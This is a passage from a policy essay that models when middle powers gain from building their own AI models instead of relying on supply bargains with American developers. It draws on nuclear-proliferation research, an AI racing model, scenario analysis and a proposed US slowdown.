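Here p is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, and L is the damage it would do to the country. L′ is the damage the same cutoff would do if the country had a home-built model, so L − L′ is the damage the model prevents. The model's yearly cost is c, and b is the value of its other yearly benefits, such as better service in the national language, easier compliance with local law, prestige and bargaining power.

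Suppose a national model somewhat below the frontier costs $5 billion a year and would cut the loss from $60 billion to $35 billion. Leaving b aside, it pays only if

p > 5 ÷ (60 − 35) = 20 per cent.

A government that expects a cutoff less often than once in five years, or a 20 per cent chance each year, would do better without the model. If the model's other benefits were worth $2 billion a year, that threshold would fall to 12 per cent.

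A coalition building at the frontier needs far more to go wrong. Leicht's price of about $500 billion over four years, which he repeats in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, comes to $125 billion a year. If p is 10 per cent, the model must avoid a loss of

$125 billion ÷ 0.10 = $1,250 billion.

That is between 3 and 4 per cent of the combined yearly output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. An eighteen-day cutoff would not do that much damage, but a year-long one might if these economies had come to depend on AI agents.

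The condition leaves out risk aversion and delay. Governments, like households, will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, which favours building. Delay weakens the case for building. A model that takes three years to build gives only seven years of protection in a ten-year programme, so the $5 billion model would need a p of about 29 per cent to meet the condition. The events of June 2026 are also almost the only evidence for estimating p, and one episode is compatible with a wide range of values.

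### Why a discount does so little

A state with its own model would probably still buy a better foreign one whenever it could. It would then pay the foreign price whether or not it builds, so that price doesn't affect its incentive to build.

A discount matters only if the home model would replace some purchases. Suppose it replaced $1 billion of them a year. That saving counts towards b, so the threshold is (5 − 1) ÷ 25 = 16 per cent. Halving the foreign price cuts the saving to $0.5 billion and raises the threshold to 18 per cent. But people use more of a cheaper service. If heavier use pushed L up to $70 billion and L′ up to $40 billion, the threshold would become

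(5 − 0.5) ÷ (70 − 40) = 15 per cent,

which is lower than before the discount. The supplier would have given away half its revenue and made building slightly more attractive.

Adopting AI can still be worthwhile even though it raises L. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adoption brings gains every year, while the extra loss occurs only if there is a cutoff. If adoption brought in $20 billion a year and raised L by $30 billion, it would still be well worth it at a p of 20 per cent, because the expected extra loss would be $6 billion. But a country that adopts more AI has more reason to care about p.

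### Six bargains compared

The table applies the condition to a state that is exactly indifferent between building and not building, with p at 20 per cent and a national model that costs $5 billion. Losses are in billions of dollars, and b is zero. The values are assumptions about what each bargain might plausibly do.

| Bargain | p | L | L′ | What the home model saves a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
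| None | 20% | 60 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Price discount | 20% | 70 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Early access for defenders | 20% | 52 | 27 | 5.0 |
| Hosted inference, with other models allowed on the machines | 20% | 50 | 35 | 3.0 |
| Guaranteed supply with a wind-down period | 10% | 50 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Joint ownership with the supplier state | 5% | 60 | 35 | 1.25 |
| Supply in return for a pledge not to build | 5% | 60 | 35, for certain | −32 |

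**Early defender access** is valuable because a power company keeps its patches after a cutoff. But a national model below the frontier could not have found the flaws those patches fix, so early access lowers L and L′ by the same amount and does not change the incentive to build that model. It does weaken the case for a coalition model at the frontier, which could have found those flaws.

**Hosted inference** in the buyer's country does not protect against government orders, so p stays the same. It lowers L if the contract lets the buyer run an open-weight model on the local machines after a cutoff. Local machines can also be attacked. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites Iran's drone attacks on data centres, a risk that no supply contract protects against.

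A **supply guarantee** lowers both the probability of a cutoff (p), through exemptions for allies, and the loss a cutoff would cause (L), through a wind-down period. A shared reserve of chips and open-weight models, similar to the uranium reserves in Russia and Kazakhstan, would lower only L.

**Joint ownership** here means a share in the supplier's own project. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to carry out frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. Washington would find it harder to cut off governments that helped pay for the model and sat on the project's board. Membership would also supply some of b, since the partners would have a say in what they use. A share in a plant in another country can still prove worthless, as Iran found with Eurodif, so the 5 per cent figure assumes that some of the machines and keys are outside the United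 States.

The **pledge** changes the condition itself. So far p has been the same whether or not the state builds. If building makes a cutoff more likely, the chance rises to some higher value p′, and the condition becomes

pL − p′L′ + b > c.

If the supplier always enforced its pledge, p′ would be 1. Building would save the state 0.05 × 60 = $3 billion a year in expected losses but expose it to a certain loss of $35 billion a year. Even if the supplier carried out its threat only one time in ten, p′ would be about 15 per cent, and building would still leave the state about $2 billion a year worse off, before counting the cost of the model.

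A small change in the assumptions would reverse the order of guaranteed supply and joint ownership, but the gap between the discount and the last three bargains would remain because it comes from which terms each bargain changes. The pledge lowers the incentive to build the most because it makes building expensive, which gives a buyer good reason to demand the most in return for it.

One measure, a tested open-weight standby, needs no supplier. If it lowered L from $60 billion to $40 billion, the national model would save only 0.20 × 5 = $1 billion a year. For office work, the standby costs tens of millions of dollars. A supplier that wants fewer competitors might reasonably help its customers set one up, for instance by depositing an older model of its own.

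### States that will build anyway

A bargain of this kind will not dissuade a state from building if b alone exceeds c. Some governments want control for its own sake. Chatham House describes sovereign AI strategies as a way for a country to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Reliable access to someone else's model provides only part of that.

Clancy and Naugle's definitions help separate two aims that governments tend to treat as one. They measure a country's national power in AI partly by the total computing capacity it can use, and its AI sovereignty by the share of that capacity it controls itself. Suppose a country has 10 units of its own and signs a deal for 30 more from an American supplier. Its capacity rises from 10 to 40 units, and its sovereignty falls from 100 to 25 per cent. A government that cares about capacity will sign, while one that cares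 about the percentage will see the deal as a loss. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects with no data behind it yet, so it cannot show which kind of government is more common.

A supplier can still affect what such a state builds. Korean and Japanese programmes that concentrate on language or factories are cheap enough for b to justify them, and they don't compete with Claude or GPT. The condition mainly affects the expensive decision to try to match frontier models.

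### What nuclear help did to weapons programmes

Governments that exported reactors faced a similar question. Helping a country with nuclear power gives it skills it could use to build a bomb, but also something to lose if it builds one. Political scientists have tried to measure which effect is larger.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Such help lowers c, the cost of building, because a state with trained physicists has already done part of the work.

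*International Security* printed responses by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues the following summer in *Correspondence* (2010). In his own research, Matthew Kroenig blames a narrower kind of help, the sharing of enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs, which he calls sensitive assistance. The causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for technical help from the IAEA when it concerned the fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to used fuel, so routing help through an international agency did not by itself remove the problem.

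Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, objects that agreements are a poor measure of what countries did. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Miller instead recorded, for each country and year from 1954 to 2000, whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started to pursue nuclear weapons. Multiplying each of his rates by its number of observations gives the number of weapons programmes it is based on.

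| Country's situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| One running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

The last rate is two and a half times the one above it, but it rests on four cases. One is Iran, which began its weapons programme after its reactor project had stopped during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the difference could easily be due to chance. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for wealth and industry or for political factors such as rivalries and alliances. In seven, the estimated effect of energy programmes on weapons programmes was negative, and in none could he distinguish the effect from zero. In one of the other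 two, energy programmes raised the odds of a weapons programme by 40 per cent, while an industrial base raised them about sevenfold. Once they had started on a bomb, states with energy programmes were also little more likely to finish it (four out of nine did, against three out of eight without).

He attributes this to the scrutiny and dependence that come with reactors. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries, analysts underestimated 15 per cent of the weapons programmes that ran alongside energy programmes and 52 per cent of those that did not. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a state with an energy programme was pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for states without an energy programme.

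Taiwan had a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and was building power reactors that would run on American fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said they had to accept them, because reactors would soon supply half of the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its programme in the same years under threats to its nuclear supplies, though in both countries the threat of losing American military protection was also a major factor.

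In Sweden's case, a low price achieved what a discount cannot achieve in the simple condition. Sweden began its energy programme partly to obtain plutonium. In the early 1960s its officials found that American enriched uranium, which Washington deliberately priced low, made cheaper electricity than their own natural uranium. The reactors they chose produced plutonium less suited to weapons and brought American inspections. The discount worked because it steered Sweden to a technology harder to turn into a bomb. An AI supplier could try the same by making its service so cheap that a ministry never assembles a training team.

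Miller calls these easy cases because all of them were friendly to the United States. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa already had nuclear energy programmes when they got the bomb. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it needed their help elsewhere.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why sanctions look weaker than they are. Since the late 1970s, when American law made them credible, they have rarely stopped a programme already under way. But governments that depended on the United States could foresee them and did not start, so the states that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose. An AI pledge would therefore have to deter a state before it hired its first training team, and would work only if the state believed the threat.

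### How far the nuclear findings carry over

*More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, by Solingen and Malnight (2023), gives reasons for caution about these statistics. It discusses a 2016 article in which Mark Bell ran three further tests on the variables from earlier studies and found that none of the variables consistently explained or predicted the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds that secrecy leaves doubt about which states had weapons programmes and when, and that small changes in how a few cases are coded can alter the results. Solingen and Malnight put more trust in comparisons of individual countries, which suggest that governments have given up weapons mostly when they were opening their economies to the world.

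With that warning, Fuhrmann's finding applies mainly to sharing engineers' training, chips and methods for large training runs, because these lower the cost of building AI. A supplier that wants to help without creating a competitor should start by sharing access to finished models. Brown and Kaplow's result suggests that an international AI agency should worry more about courses on training a model than about teaching hospitals to use one.

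Miller's work is the main support for using dependence as a restraint, but the comparison with AI is weakest on whether a state can replace what it loses. If the United States had cut off reactor fuel, a Taiwanese bomb could not have replaced the lost electricity. A state that lost Claude for building its own model would still have that model. The more capable the model, the smaller L′ and the weaker the threat. Detection would also be harder, because inspectors would struggle to tell training from heavy use.

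Pressing for a formal pledge can also weaken a supplier's influence. Power Systems Design reports that Miller wants Washington to revive its reactor exports, since it has become a marginal seller in a market that Russia dominates, and to drop its demand that customers renounce enrichment, a promise the UAE made. A supplier has leverage only over its customers, so if the United States required every buyer of its AI to renounce frontier training, some would take Chinese models instead, and Washington would lose its leverage over the states it worried about.

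### Does access spread dangerous capability?

Suppliers can fairly object that a bargain may leave the world no safer if it stops a state from building a model by giving it one, because the state ends up with the dangerous ability either way.

That objection is largely right for weights and training methods, and Fuhrmann's results suggest that know-how spreads into uses that suppliers did not intend. The objection is much weaker for API access, which the supplier can monitor and withdraw. A state that builds its own model escapes that supervision, so API access can be safer even if it makes the state somewhat more capable.

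Refusing access also creates dangers. In his *Roadmap*, Leicht argues that middle powers' safety from AI-driven threats depends on access to the best foreign defences. A hospital system that cannot use the strongest model to find its flaws remains exposed to attackers who may use one that is a few months older. The supplier's fear is most convincing for models with the cyber safeguards removed and for states with poor security, but it does little to justify withholding an ordinary subscription.

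### A latent option to build

States may also sign and then keep everything they need to build later, which nuclear experts call latency. Japan is the usual example, because it separates plutonium from used fuel and could probably make a weapon quickly.

Japan has not chosen to build a nuclear weapon, and its nuclear industry is part of the reason. Miller cites research showing that after North Korea's first test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because it might disrupt their plans to reprocess spent fuel. The companies with the relevant skills had the most to lose. The same could happen in AI if a country's best engineers worked for firms that sold products built on American models.

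Latency, or keeping the ability to build later, is also cheap compared with building. Suppose a state keeps a small team for $0.3 billion a year instead of spending $5 billion on a national model. It can start building if p rises, for example after a hostile election result in the supplier country. Any bargain is then easier to sign because the state gives up less, but the bargain has to keep working because the state will repeat the calculation every year. Suppliers should probably accept that. If they demanded that buyers give up the option entirely, buyers would want more in return for their pledge, and the demand would protect suppliers only against states they were already willing to cut off.

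The option to build frontier AI loses value faster than the option to build nuclear weapons. A 1960s bomb design still works, but a team that last trained a large model two years ago would have much to relearn.

### A third competitor in a two-country race

What Canada or South Korea builds may not matter if the dangerous race is between the United States and China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to show when it would matter.

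Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI avoids a disaster equals the winner's level of care. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

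Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ and takes care s. The team in second place can win by taking slightly less care than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The most care the leader can take is therefore proportional to its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5, its level of care can be at most 0.6, and at that level the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

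Adding a coalition of middle powers changes nothing if it is further behind than the second team and feels no more enmity. If it comes within 0.1 of the leader with the same enmity as the second team, the leader's care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. A friendlier coalition at that distance, with an enmity (e) of 0.2 towards the leader, would do less harm, because the leader's care would be 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5.

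The numbers are only illustrative, and real governments don't know each other's skill so precisely. The paper finds that knowing rivals' skill increases the danger, and that more teams and more enmity can too. In an access bargain, fear of a race gives suppliers no reason to discourage a Korean model a year behind the frontier, because it would not pressure anyone to be less careful. A coalition near the frontier would create that pressure, particularly if years of cutoffs had made it hostile.

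*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that such a coalition would probably not catch up. Once AI does most of the research that improves AI, the best system also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, the joint project would neither worsen the race nor provide much insurance, and L′ would stay close to L however much the partners spent. China has so far stayed within months of the American frontier, which counts against this argument, though AI research is only now becoming heavily automated.

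The race also affects middle powers in the other direction. If the superpowers treat AI as a weapon and guard it from third countries, as Leicht expects they would, p rises for everyone. Calmer relations between Washington and Beijing might do more to discourage other countries from building their own AI than any clause in an access contract.

### Whether more builders would be a useful check

Some people would reject the aim altogether. If a few American companies and one government hold all the strongest models, they gain power over everyone else, and a second democratic source would limit that power. In the interview, Leicht worries that a dominant power might one day want a weaker country's land or a military base on it, and that a country without economic leverage could do little about it. The value of that leverage belongs in b, and for a small state next to a large one it could exceed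 everything else in the condition.

As Urenco did for enriched uranium, a second frontier developer would improve buyers' bargaining position and add another place from which secrets could leak.

Belfield's proposed allied partnership aims to provide a check on dangerous uses of AI without adding another competitor. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or a large technology company. Partners with votes and their own inspectors could object to a dangerous use from inside, but they might not be able to stop it, because the host country would control the buildings. A coalition that doubts the host's good faith would be right to want its own model, but it should expect building one to cost money and tighten the race.

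### Where Carnegie's scenarios put the incentive

The answer also depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors describe four worlds, which differ in the speed of progress and the size of the frontier gap. In Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, laboratories learn to block distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and Washington has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems. The names of the other three suggest that Tiered Access combines a large gap with slow progress, Transform or Die a small gap with fast progress, and Adopt for Advantage a small gap with slow progress.

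Chokepoint World raises both p and L, which looks like the best case for building. But it is a bad case for a national model below the frontier. Suppose p is 30 per cent and a cutoff costs the country $200 billion. If the home model is so far behind that the loss is still $190 billion, it saves only $3 billion a year and does not cover its $5 billion cost. A frontier model shared by a coalition might cut a collective loss from $2,000 billion to $400 billion, which would save

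0.30 × 1,600 = $480 billion a year,

nearly four times Leicht's price. The trouble is that Washington would be least willing to sell the chips in just this world.

When the gap is small, open-weight models keep L low, and building is worthwhile only for a state with a large b. An ordinary national model therefore has its best chance in Tiered Access, where slow progress lets it stay useful for years. Guaranteed supply matters most in Chokepoint World, but that is also where the supplier gives up the most by providing it, so a government that wants it should try to get it before anyone knows which world has arrived. This is similar to Carnegie's general advice to keep options open and hedge against the most dangerous futures.

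### What an American slowdown would change

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. The laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

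Although a wait of that length is short for a legislator, frontier AI can change a lot in that time. If Chinese developers kept their pace through one American wait, the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for their best open-weight model could shrink to between 3 and 33 days. It would probably shrink less, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. The lag in cybersecurity is longer, so more of it would remain.

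For a middle power, a smaller lag means a better free fallback and a lower L. It would also make catching up cheaper. Leicht expected a joint project to cost about $100 billion more for every six months of delay, so one wait of 60 to 90 days might cut the total by some $33 billion to $50 billion. A $50 billion cut would lower the yearly cost from $125 billion to about $113 billion. With p still at 10 per cent, the loss the coalition would have to avoid would fall from $1,250 billion to about $1,125 billion. Repeated waits would save more, but one wait hardly changes the decision.

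The effect on p could go either way. Testing before release might have caught the Fable 5 bypass and avoided the order that cut off every foreign user. But a government with the legal power to block training would have one more way to stop a model, and officials who worry about losing the lead during a delay may want to deny foreigners access to it. Buyers should ask for their guarantees to be written into the same law.

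A slowdown would also make its allies' restraint more valuable to the United States. In the racing model, a leader can be careful only while its rivals stay far enough behind, so an American government that had agreed to wait would care a good deal whether a coalition of its allies used those months to catch up. The allies could promise not to catch up while the waits continued, in exchange for the same access that American companies get. This promise would be much easier to make than a permanent one, and it would end automatically if the United States resumed full speed.
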